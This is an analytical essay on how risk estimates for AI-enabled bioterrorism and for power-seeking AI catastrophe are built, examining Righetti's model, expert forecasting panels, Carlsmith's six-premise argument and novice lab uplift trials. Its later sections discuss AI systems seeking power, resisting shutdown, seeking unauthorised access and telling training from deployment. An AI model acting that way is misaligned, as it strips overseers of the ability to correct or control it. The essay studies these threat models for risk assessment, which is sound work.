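The AI scenario assumes particular results from two tests. The first is a trial that nobody has run in this form. Researchers would randomly divide 100 STEM graduates into two groups and give them three months and a laboratory to complete a demanding virology task. One group would have the best AI systems without safeguards, and the other would have the internet and AI from 2023. The scenario assumes that the first group's success rate is 10 percentage points higher. In the second test, it assumes that judges give AI-assisted attack plans an average of 7 out of 9. Teams with only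 the internet scored 3.5 in 2023.

Multiplying the central values for each group gives the following results.

| Group | Able to attack, without AI | Yearly risk, without AI | Able to attack, with AI | Yearly risk, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology doctorates | 20,000 | 0.12% | 40,000 | 0.24% |
| STEM graduates | 52,000 | 0.03% | 572,000 | 0.69% |
| Everyone else | 52,000 | 0.01% | 520,000 | 0.21% |
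| Total | 124,000 | 0.16% | 1.1 million | 1.14% |

Running Righetti's simulation gives 0.15% and 1.05%, which reproduces the headline probabilities. Without AI, people with doctorates account for three quarters of the risk, although they are by far the smallest group. With AI, most of the risk comes from STEM graduates.

The trial result changes only the success rate of STEM graduates, which rises from 1% to 11%. This alone lifts the yearly risk from 0.16% to 0.47%. Righetti also assumes that AI doubles the success rate of people with doctorates and multiplies everyone else's by ten, which brings the risk to 0.69%. Finally, he doubles the willingness of the two larger groups, reasoning that people are more likely to try something that might work, and the risk reaches 1.14%. When the changes are made in this order, the trial accounts for about a third of the rise and his further assumptions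 account for the rest.

The second test doesn't change the numbers, because Righetti assumes that AI would help with planning but that the people who now got through the laboratory work would be less exceptional than before, and that these two effects roughly cancel out.

Adding the full 10 points to the success rate also assumes that would-be attackers would persist as long as paid trial participants. Righetti estimates that only 32% of attackers who put in one month's effort would continue for three. If only those people gained the 10 points, the success rate of STEM graduates would rise to 4.2%, and the total risk would rise to 0.26% with nothing else changed. These figures may be too low, since a few attackers would persist for much longer than the trial and could gain more from AI.

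### From a probability to deaths and dollars

Righetti's death estimates are harder to reproduce. Multiplying 2.5 million by 0.16% gives about 4,000 deaths a year, and multiplying it by 1.14% gives about 28,000, but he reports 2,000 and 14,000. His figures are medians of his simulated results, whereas the 2.5 million is an average.

The mean is the right measure of expected deaths because it accounts for rare, very large epidemics. Righetti's 90% ranges run from 146 to 35,000 deaths without AI and from 1,200 to 305,000 with it. If the distributions are lognormal, those ranges and his medians give means of about 8,000 and 58,000. AI would then add about 50,000 expected deaths a year, four times his headline figure of 12,000. Not using the mean makes the published result too low, but the mistake in the rate of attempts probably makes it too high.

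Righetti values each death at $8.75 million, following US government practice, which puts the damage from 12,000 deaths at about $105 billion. At $1.3 million per death, the lowest alternative he lists, the total would be $16 billion. The choice matters because he compares the total with the threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's safety framework, which is thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

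The headline figures for GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* differ between the abstract on its web page and the full report. The abstract gives a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, about 10,000 deaths and $120 billion, while the full report gives 0.15% to 1.0%, 12,000 deaths and about $100 billion.

These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs. For people with doctorates, who account for most of the risk without AI, willingness and the size of the epidemic each contribute 38% of the spread in deaths under the lognormal rule of thumb. Laboratory success, the factor that the trial would measure, contributes about 10%.

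Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model and entered their own values. Righetti describes their medians as similar to his, which is true for the risk without AI. But in the AI scenario, the specialists' median estimate of the yearly risk tripled from 0.2% to 0.6%, while his rose sevenfold. Their median for expected deaths went from 5,000 to 7,000. Some reviewers' 90% ranges for the same factor didn't overlap. The reviewers had read a draft with his estimates and reasons, which would tend to pull their answers towards his.

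### One question for a whole panel

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) took the second approach, asking forecasters for the whole probability. The researchers recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They asked for the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute (FRI), which ran the study, calls it the largest ever study of expert views on how language models might enable the use of bioweapons.

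According to the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI systems reached several capabilities. One was matching a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems.

The 1.5% is entirely an elicited input, based on the respondents' judgment of how far the risk rises. As in SaferAI's lookup tables, the test score only determines which question they are asked. An expert who believes many people want to cause an epidemic and lack only the skill might multiply the estimate by ten, while one who believes almost nobody wants to might raise it by a tenth.

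In a follow-up survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues put a similar question to 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, but also counted outbreaks that caused at least $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

Some answers in the 2025 study suggest that respondents misread the questions. Righetti reports that two people estimated that one in a thousand members of a group would spend a month trying to make an epidemic weapon in 2026. Even among the 150,000 people with relevant doctorates, that would mean 150 would-be attackers that year. Answers to whether anyone already knows of a virus that could start an epidemic clustered near yes and near no. A median between the two clusters may describe a view that hardly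 anyone holds.

The panel also estimated the risk with safeguards in place. Like the 1.5%, these figures are judgments, since respondents had to imagine how much a safeguard would reduce attacks. In a related answer quoted by Righetti, the median expert thought that about 10% of STEM graduates could obtain the genetic material for one dangerous virus if the law did not require suppliers to screen orders. He gives the panel's range as 1% to 10%. If the 1% is the answer with compulsory screening, the panel expected the rule to stop nine out of ten people who would otherwise succeed at that step.

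### The one forecast that can be checked

Most respondents on the panel did not expect AI systems to outperform human experts on the virology test until after 2030. Testing by Seth Donoughe, a co-author of the study, showed that AI systems had already done so.

This mistake was about AI, and it doesn't show that the 1.5% is too high or too low. It does give us less reason to trust the panel's forecasts about AI, because the respondents misjudged what existing systems could do on a test directly related to their subject. It also changes how to read the two headline numbers, because at least one condition for the higher figure was already met when the respondents treated it as a distant possibility.

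Estimates made after the real result did not move towards the 1.5% that the panel had given for the imagined one. Parry and colleagues ran their survey after AI systems had passed the test, and the median estimate was still 0.3%. It fell to 0.2% once respondents had seen the results of a laboratory trial with novices. The comparison is loose, because most of the respondents may have been different people and the 1.5% depended on several capabilities together. Still, it suggests that a conditional forecast may be a better measure of how people respond to an imagined event than of what they will believe when it happens.

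### Steps or whole judgments

Righetti published the steps of the calculation, so readers can find mistakes. They can work out that 32 plots do not give a rate of 0.1 attempts per million person-years, replace the value and recalculate the result. A reader who doubts the panel's 0.3% has no such steps to correct. But a forecaster who estimates the overall probability directly can account for accidents, organised groups and states, which Righetti's formula leaves out.

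The panel also answered questions about individual steps, so its parts can be compared with its whole. Respondents put the share of people with doctorates who would try in a given year at around 10 per million, about 30 times the value Righetti chose. With that rate, the panel's 11% for laboratory success and his values for the remaining factors, the yearly risk from this group alone is

150,000 × 11% × 67% × 10 per million × 20% ≈ 2.2%

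This is about seven times the 0.3% that the median expert gave for epidemics from all human causes. The higher threshold of 100,000 deaths explains little of the gap, since Righetti's range implies that 95% of epidemics in his model would exceed it. Multiplying medians from different questions is crude, and he considers some of the panel's answers on willingness unreasonably high. But if the panel's answers on the individual steps are that unreliable, its answer on the total needs other support.

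Publishing a model's steps doesn't make modellers agree. Righetti cites two analysts of nuclear terrorism, Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, who used similar models but reached vastly different conclusions.

The two approaches also give different weight to laboratory results. Parry and colleagues asked their respondents to imagine that 25% of novices succeeded at three laboratory tasks with AI and 5% without it. The median risk estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a gain of 20 percentage points roughly doubled it. In Righetti's model, a gain of 10 points raises the risk sevenfold. His task is harder and closer to what an attacker would need to do, which justifies some of the difference. Without his added assumptions about willingness and the other two groups, the risk in his model rises threefold, which is much closer to the panel's result.

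### When two estimates agree

Righetti estimated a yearly risk of 0.15% without AI, and the panel's median was 0.3%. For his AI scenario he estimated about 1%, and the survey's result for the closest question was about 2%. He presents these comparisons as a sanity check and says he did not know the panel's result for the risk without AI. Agreement within a factor of two on such an uncertain quantity would be impressive if the two methods were independent.

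Righetti's model and the panel study overlap in both people and data. Righetti is the panel study's second author. His model uses the panel's answers to estimate laboratory success and how long attackers would persist, and he consulted those answers on most of the other factors. He thanks three of his co-authors on the panel study, Donoughe, James Black and Ezra Karger, among others, for discussions and interviews. FRI recommended the five superforecasters who reviewed his model, choosing them for the quality of their answers in the same survey. He notes that the panel's answers on deaths per epidemic should count as validation rather than as independent evidence.

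Righetti and the panel also drew on the same small public literature. If it overstates how difficult the work is, or understates how many people have tried, both would probably make the same mistake.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. When n estimates are equally uncertain and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, their average is worth

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With an illustrative correlation of 0.2, the 68 members of the panel are worth fewer than five independent people, and a panel of any size would be worth at most five. If the errors in Righetti's model and the panel's median have a correlation of 0.8, the two together are worth 1.1 estimates. Nobody has measured either correlation, but the overlap makes a low value for the second one hard to defend.

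Respondents who see each other's answers can also converge without becoming more accurate. The range of answers narrowed considerably in the second round of the follow-up survey. Parry and colleagues attribute this to the trial results and to others' forecasts, but respondents saw both at the same time, so the two effects can't be separated.

Waiting for events won't settle the matter either, because it would take about 190 consecutive years without a human-caused epidemic to favour a yearly risk of 0.3% over 1.5% by ten to one, far longer than for worms. Evidence on the individual factors could come sooner. Righetti suggests that security agencies may hold private records of people who intended such attacks. Those records would provide evidence about willingness, one of the two factors that contribute most to the uncertainty.

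## Multi-step estimates of AI catastrophe

No AI system has ever taken control from humanity, so anyone estimating the chance of that has no past cases to count, whereas modellers of misuse have at least a few real attacks to start from. One alternative is to split the event into steps and judge how likely each step is. The best-known attempt is by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk.

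Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimates the chance that AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 because they seek power in ways their designers did not intend. He defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, such as extinction. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or hacking. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what they could do with more power.

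### Six premises and a product of 5%

Each probability in the table assumes that all the premises above it are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
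| Some deployed systems seek power and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. He calls the numbers subjective and unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

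In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He left the six original values unchanged, so readers can't tell which he would now revise. Raising the probability of the takeover premise alone from 40% to 78% would bring the total to 10%, as would raising each of the first five values by about a seventh, for instance from 65% to 74%.

*Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* is a review by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with replies from Carlsmith. In one reply, Carlsmith says he has been considering a change to the takeover premise, because a world in which AI does a trillion dollars of damage may already be close to one in which it takes over.

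### What supports each probability

The 65% for feasibility is Carlsmith's own forecast, which draws on other people's forecasts. His colleague Ajeya Cotra extrapolated trends in machine learning, using the human brain as a benchmark, and put the chance of "transformative" AI by 2070 above 65%. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040 at 54%. In a 2017 survey, experts put the chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2066 at more than 30% or more than 50%, depending on the wording. They put the chance of full automation of labour by that year at only 3% or 10%, although the two events are nearly the same. Carlsmith advises against giving the survey's numbers much weight.

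His main reason for the 80% on incentives is that planning and an understanding of the world are useful for many tasks people want done. But he notes that people have often argued that AI systems will need the same abilities humans need for a task, and that this reasoning has a poor track record. He bases that on his impression and doesn't count how often such predictions failed. His examples, such as GPT-3 and the game-playing system AlphaStar, date from 2021 or earlier, so they don't show how today's systems plan.

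An OpenAI experiment supports part of the case that alignment will be hard. Researchers trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated room with movable blocks and ramps. They rewarded players only for hiding or finding, but the hiders learned to lock blocks and ramps in place to keep the seekers out, and the seekers learned to move a ramp to get in. This shows that training can teach a system to control resources nobody rewarded it for controlling. The researchers weren't trying to prevent this behavior, so the experiment doesn't show how often it would happen in systems whose makers were trying to prevent it.

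For the trillion-dollar premise, Carlsmith cites estimated losses from past disasters: about $160 billion for Hurricane Katrina, $770 billion for Chernobyl and $16 trillion for Covid-19 in the United States. He uses these figures only to convey how much a trillion dollars is. He arrives at the 65% for this premise by weighing the likely response to early failures against competition between developers and poor international cooperation.

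The takeover premise comes closest to having a reference class. Carlsmith lists technologies that people have restrained, including human cloning, chemical weapons, and nuclear power after its accidents. Soares answers with Covid-19, which he calls a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and predicts that governments still won't stop risky research on viruses. Both have picked cases that suit their view. To get a frequency, someone would have to list all the dangerous technologies that gave such a warning and count how many of them governments then brought under control, which neither author does.

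Carlsmith says he hasn't thought much about the last premise. He argues against the hope that any sufficiently intelligent system will arrive at good values, on the grounds that a system built to lose at chess wouldn't start trying to win as it became more intelligent.

All six values are assumed inputs. Research and history inform some of them, but none is a frequency or is calculated from one.

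### Twelve reviewers and a range of several million

Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to review the argument and published estimates from 12 of them. These estimates are elicited inputs, since the reviewers all answered the same fixed questions. The table includes the 10 who gave a value for every premise, with Carlsmith for comparison. Soares's row uses the quick six-step estimate in his review.

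| Reviewer | Feasible | Incentives | Alignment hard | $1 trillion damage | Takeover | Catastrophe | Product | Own total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Anonymous | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
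| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% | 5% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | 69% | over 77% |

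The other two reviewers gave totals of 2% and less than 0.001%. The highest of all 12 totals is more than three million times the lowest, and the median is a little under 3%.

The reviewers may disagree more than their estimates show, because they had seen Carlsmith's numbers before giving their own. Four gave the same 80% as he did for the incentives premise, and Leopold Aschenbrenner matched him on three of the six premises.

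To find which premise contributes most to the reviewers' disagreement, we can again take logarithms, which turn each reviewer's product into a sum. A premise's share of the disagreement is the covariance between the logarithms of the answers to it and the logarithms of the products, divided by the variance of the logarithms of the products. Unlike the formula for models that publish only ranges, this one doesn't require the inputs to be independent.

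| Premise | Share, all ten reviewers | Share without Thorstad |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | 1% | 19% |
| Incentives | 9% | 4% |
| Alignment hard | 46% | 24% |
| $1 trillion damage | 7% | 18% |
| Takeover | 36% | 24% |
| Catastrophe | under 1% | 10% |

The difficulty of alignment accounts for the largest share of the disagreement among the ten reviewers, but only because of one of them, the philosopher David Thorstad. Without him, alignment difficulty and the takeover premise each account for about a quarter, and feasibility and damage for not much less. Settling any one of these questions would still leave the other nine reviewers far apart.

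The nine reviewers' totals are also far apart because each reviewer's answers to the six questions are correlated. If those answers were independent of one another, the variance of the logged totals would be about two fifths as large. A reviewer who expects alignment to be hard also tends to expect that governments will respond badly and that a takeover will succeed. The six answers therefore partly reflect a general outlook, which evidence about any single premise would change little.

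Some of the disagreement may be about wording. Participants in a later workshop found that a trillion dollars of damage made little sense as a stage in a takeover by quiet manipulation. They also pointed out that some developers could succeed at alignment even if it is hard, so the later answers depend on whether a reviewer imagines safe AI systems helping with defence.

### The criticism of the case for power-seeking

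Thorstad mainly criticized a claim that Carlsmith calls instrumental convergence. Under this claim, an AI system that plans well in pursuit of a faulty goal will by default seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad wanted more arguments for this claim. He also asked what exactly counts as planning and how much of the world a system must understand, and he doubted that humanity's loss of power would be permanent.

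Carlsmith illustrates the claim with an AI system that runs an electricity grid for two towns. Its goal is slightly wrong, so in certain storms it supplies only one of them. This is harmful but doesn't threaten humanity. To do that, the system would have to work out that extra computing power or resistance to being switched off would help it supply the favoured town, and then act on this. Carlsmith accepts that instrumental convergence is an empirical claim and that training might produce a system that never considers such plans. But he doubts that it is easy to train a system that understands the benefits of power and consistently ignores them.

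A related objection, also raised by the reviewer Ben Levinstein, is that people are not especially power-seeking. Carlsmith replies that this is because gaining power usually requires too much of them. For example, few people try to found a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. The reply works for AI systems that weigh drawbacks and benefits roughly as people do, but the critics question, among other things, whether AI systems would do so.

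Thorstad is right that the usefulness of power doesn't prove that trained systems will seek it. But this gap in the argument is a reason to be unsure of the alignment premise, and by giving it a probability of 0.1%, he treats it as almost certainly false. With Carlsmith's other five values, 0.1% lowers the estimated probability of catastrophe to 0.013%, or about one in 7,800. A sceptic who gave the premise 10% would get 1.3%.

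### Replacing single values with distributions

"'Dissolving' AI Risk", a 2022 essay by a writer using the name Froolow, replaced each of the six point estimates with a distribution. This lowered the estimated risk, but the result depends on which summary of the distribution one uses.

A two-step example shows why. Suppose a modeller thinks each step is equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance, and that the steps are independent. The average for each step is 50%, so the point estimate for both is 25%. The distribution of the product looks like this:

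| Chances of the two steps | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Both 10% | 1% | 1/4 |
| One 10%, one 90% | 9% | 1/2 |
| Both 90% | 81% | 1/4 |

The median is 9%, much lower than the point estimate, but the mean is 25%. In 400 such worlds, we would expect 100 catastrophes, with one among the 100 safest worlds, 18 among the 200 in the middle and 81 among the 100 most dangerous. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention needs the mean, because most of the catastrophes happen in worlds far more dangerous than the typical one the median describes.

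If two things must go right for humanity to *survive*, and each has a 10% or a 90% chance, the same calculation gives a median survival chance of 9%. The median risk is then 91% and the mean 75%. Uncertainty now seems to raise the risk, so the apparent change in risk comes from choosing which outcome to split into steps.

A team of modellers found the same effect after rebuilding Carlsmith's argument in Analytica, a program for building probabilistic models. Users can set the six probabilities with sliders or load a reviewer's values. The team also converted the reviewers' answers on each premise to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and fitted a bell-shaped curve to them. Using log-odds kept every probability between 0% and 100%. As the team added uncertainty to Carlsmith's values, the median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75% while the mean hardly moved, and they concluded that the fall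 in risk was an illusion.

They contrast this with a 2018 paper that used the same mathematics to study why nobody has detected alien civilisations. That paper estimated the probability that our galaxy contains no other civilisation, which depends on the low end of the distribution, so adding uncertainty does change the answer. The risk of catastrophe depends instead on the mean.

The Analytica model treats the premises as independent, although the team acknowledges that they probably aren't. Under that assumption, the fitted curves imply that only about one expert in ten would put the risk above 15%, but three of the 12 reviewers put it at 30% or more. For the ten reviewers who answered fully, averaging the answers to each premise and then multiplying the averages gives 7.6%, while multiplying each reviewer's answers first and then averaging the products gives 17%. The difference comes from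 reviewers who gave high answers to every premise, chiefly Daniel Kokotajlo and Soares. Deciding whether to average opinions at all, and whose to include, also takes judgment.

The team also let users combine the six-step result with an "outside view", an estimate based on broad comparisons rather than the details. The comparisons are with past predictions of human extinction, which have been wrong so far, the record of futurists, and new species that displaced old ones. The modellers mention a tendency to forget that people react to warnings, which would make predictions of disaster too gloomy. Workshop participants recommended giving the outside view as much weight as the six steps, more than the model's default. If the six steps gave 5% and the outside view 1%, the average would be 3% with equal weights and 4% with three times as much weight on the six steps.

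The outside view adds more assumed inputs. Users enter their own numbers for how much risk the reference classes imply and how much weight that estimate should have, instead of working from counted cases like the terrorist plots in the bioterrorism model.

### Whether many steps push the answer down

Soares argues that multiplying probabilities across several steps produces a low answer whatever the topic, because people like to seem reasonably uncertain and so give each step something near 50%. Three steps at 50% multiply to 12.5%, and six to about 1.6%. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% lies between the two, so Soares suspects it reflects the method more than the evidence.

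He thinks people make the mistake because they don't update as they go down the list. If the first few steps really happened, whoever predicted them was probably right about how the world works, so the later steps should get probabilities close to 100%. His own numbers show a little of this effect, since they multiply to 77% in a three-step version of the argument and to 69% in the six-step version. Kokotajlo shared the worry, and his overall estimate of 65% is one and a half times the product of his six answers.

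Carlsmith had raised the problem in his report that splitting a forecast into more steps can make the estimate too low. He also gave a three-step version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. Three steps should have given a higher number if the result depended mainly on the number of steps, so this is some evidence against the objection. The evidence is weak, however, because he already had the six premises in mind and tried to keep the versions consistent. He adds that a single overall judgment has the opposite fault, because it can hide how many things must go wrong. In an online discussion of the report, a forecaster said that people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, such as a war after a border clash, and that splitting the question helps correct this.

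In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith argues that some events do require many things to happen, such as being hit by lightning while being eaten by a shark, shortly after winning the lottery. The probability of such an event should be a product of small numbers. In his view, an argument should be split where its parts are separate. He thinks almost every AI takeover scenario includes the last three premises, so requiring them rules out few scenarios. A catastrophe could still happen if one of the other premises were false, for example if a laboratory released a dangerous system by accident, but he doubts that such cases make up half of the risk.

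Soares also objects to treating catastrophe, rather than survival, as the outcome that requires several conditions to hold. One could equally say that humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and work on it competently. Multiplying illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions gives a 22.5% chance of survival and a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Carlsmith had restated his premises in positive terms, but as a list in which any one condition is enough for survival, so the chance of survival was still 95%.

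Carlsmith replies that the survival version is weak because it assumes humanity survives only if all three conditions hold. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or with researchers who are merely adequate. If the chance of survival were 50% instead of zero when any condition failed, the overall chance would be 22.5% + 77.5% × 50%, or about 61%. The catastrophe version similarly assigns no risk to routes outside its six premises, which Carlsmith covers with his extra percentage point or two.

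Neither version is obviously the neutral one, so the choice of structure is an assumed input. That choice matters more here than in the misuse models, where the steps at least follow what attackers have to do. A fair test would be to ask the same people for a catastrophe version, a survival version and a direct estimate, in random order, and see how much their answers differ.

### How a test result could enter the product

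Carlsmith cites evidence about AI systems as reasons for his probabilities. The hide-and-seek experiment, for example, makes the alignment premise more believable, but no formula connects it to the 40% he assigns to that premise. The Analytica model works the same way, since its users enter probabilities and weights. One of the modellers suggested that technical forecasts could supply the early probabilities, but that the later ones depend on politics and would have to come from experts or war games, as would estimates for a war over Taiwan.

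Tests can still provide evidence about parts of the argument. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches its claims to Carlsmith's premises and adds situational awareness as a precondition. A system has situational awareness if it is aware that it is an AI system and can tell whether it is in training or in use, which researchers can test in existing systems. To use a test result in a quantitative model, a modeller would also need to estimate how much more likely that result is if the premise is true than if it is false.

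Suppose a laboratory tests whether a new system tries to get access it isn't allowed to have, and it does. A modeller judges that this result was three times as likely if the alignment premise is true than if it is false. The premise starts at 40%, or odds of 2 to 3, and the test raises the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%. With the other values unchanged, the total rises from 5.1% to 8.6%. A second modeller thinks the test was so artificial that the result was only 1.2 times as likely, which raises the premise to 44% and the total to 5.7%. Both modellers used the same test result, and their totals differ only because they judged the ratio differently. The lookup tables in the cyber models similarly depend on what an expert thinks a puzzle score means.

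The early premises can also come true. A reader who decides that the systems Carlsmith describes now exist, and that companies have strong reasons to build them, can set the first two probabilities to 100%. The other four multiply to 9.9%, close to his revised estimate, even if the reader keeps his original values for alignment and takeover. The same change raises Thorstad's total to only about 0.00015%, and Soares's to 81%.

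## Controlled trials and incident records: what measurements say about the judged inputs

Researchers have since measured only a few of the inputs that these models based on judgment. Most of the evidence concerns how likely people without training are to succeed at laboratory work, which is an input to the biological models, and how much AI raises that likelihood. AI developers have also tested whether their systems help people write better attack plans. Trials cannot measure how many people would attempt an attack. For cybercrime, the main evidence from outside test settings comes from incident records.

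### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, reported the largest public trial of this kind. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Between June and August 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks. The team told them only the goal of each task. The tasks used harmless materials but together resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

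The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed them. The ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

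The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues sized the trial assuming that 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it. Forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Other results were more favourable to AI. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, with the clearest difference in growing cells (69% against 55%). More of its members also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. But participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which a novice would struggle to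 notice.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and the chance of completing all three core tasks by 1.32. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome, but it uses much more of the trial's data.

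Righetti, who wrote the bioterrorism model, is one of the trial's two senior authors, and the trial resembles the hypothetical one behind his AI scenario. That scenario assumes AI raises the success rate by 10 percentage points. In the real trial, the rate was 1.4 points lower with AI, and a standard 95% interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +7 points. AI from mid-2025 therefore probably didn't produce the increase he assumed. However, he imagined STEM graduates working for three months on a harder task, while the real participants had 156 hours, or about a month of full-time work.

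The trial also gives some indication of how often novices succeed without AI. In the internet group, 6.6% succeeded, whereas Righetti's model uses 1% for STEM graduates. The trial was easier than a real attempt because the team supplied the laboratory and materials and let people treat each task separately. The 6.6% is therefore a transferred input for his model, and probably too high.

Hong and colleagues advise against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The models date from 2025, and newer models or biology-specific tools might help more. Participants also had only four hours of training in using AI.

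### Small trials and tasks on a computer

A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, points the other way but is too small to be conclusive. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), ten employees without laboratory experience were asked to make bacteria produce a particular protein. On the first attempt, three of the five who could use OpenAI's o1 model succeeded, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about one time in four. Specialists also helped people who got stuck, which makes the success rates harder to interpret.

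Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that such trials shouldn't aim for statistical significance, and that researchers learn more by recording where people get stuck. For example, when they tried an earlier version of ChatGPT that used video and sound, it kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Observations like this help explain how AI assists or misleads a novice, but a trial with ten people is too small to provide a reliable number for a risk model.

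AI helps novices much more with biology tasks done entirely on a computer than with laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares the laboratory trial with a study of computer tasks, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Better AI probably doesn't explain the difference between 4.16 and the laboratory trial's 1.4, because the two studies had AI models in common. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4 among the models in the computer study, and participants in the laboratory trial could use all three.

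A modeller who wants a measured value for uplift therefore has to decide which of these activities is closer to the step being modelled. The physical trial is clearly closer to laboratory work, and the other study would be closer to designing something on a computer, although being four times as accurate doesn't make someone four times as likely to complete a whole project.

### Combining the trial with an earlier belief

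Suppose a modeller believed before the trial that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at laboratory work by 3, with a 90% range from 1.2 to 7.5. No panel supplied this hypothetical prior. On a log scale, the prior and the trial result are both roughly bell-shaped.

The prior has its centre at ln 3 = 1.10. A 90% range spans 3.29 standard deviations, so its standard deviation is ln(7.5/1.2)/3.29 = 0.56. The trial estimate has its centre at ln 1.4 = 0.34. A 95% interval spans 3.92 standard deviations, which gives ln(2.62/0.74)/3.92 = 0.32. Each curve then gets a weight of one divided by its variance:

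weight on the trial = (1/0.32²) ÷ (1/0.32² + 1/0.56²) ≈ 75%

combined estimate = 0.75 × 0.34 + 0.25 × 1.10 = 0.53, and e^0.53 ≈ 1.7

The modeller should now believe that AI multiplies success by about 1.7, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 2.7. The next table shows the results for other priors.

| Prior median | Prior 90% range | Weight on the trial | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 0.6–3.75 | 75% | 1.4× |
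| 3× | 1.2–7.5 | 75% | 1.7× |
| 10× | 4–25 | 75% | 2.3× |
| 3× | 2–4.5 | 37% | 2.3× |

The first and third priors differ by a factor of nearly seven, but the estimates after the trial differ by a factor of only 1.6. In the last row, a modeller who was more confident that AI triples success gives the trial only about a third of the weight. One trial can therefore bring modellers' estimates close together if their priors were vague, but not if they were already confident.

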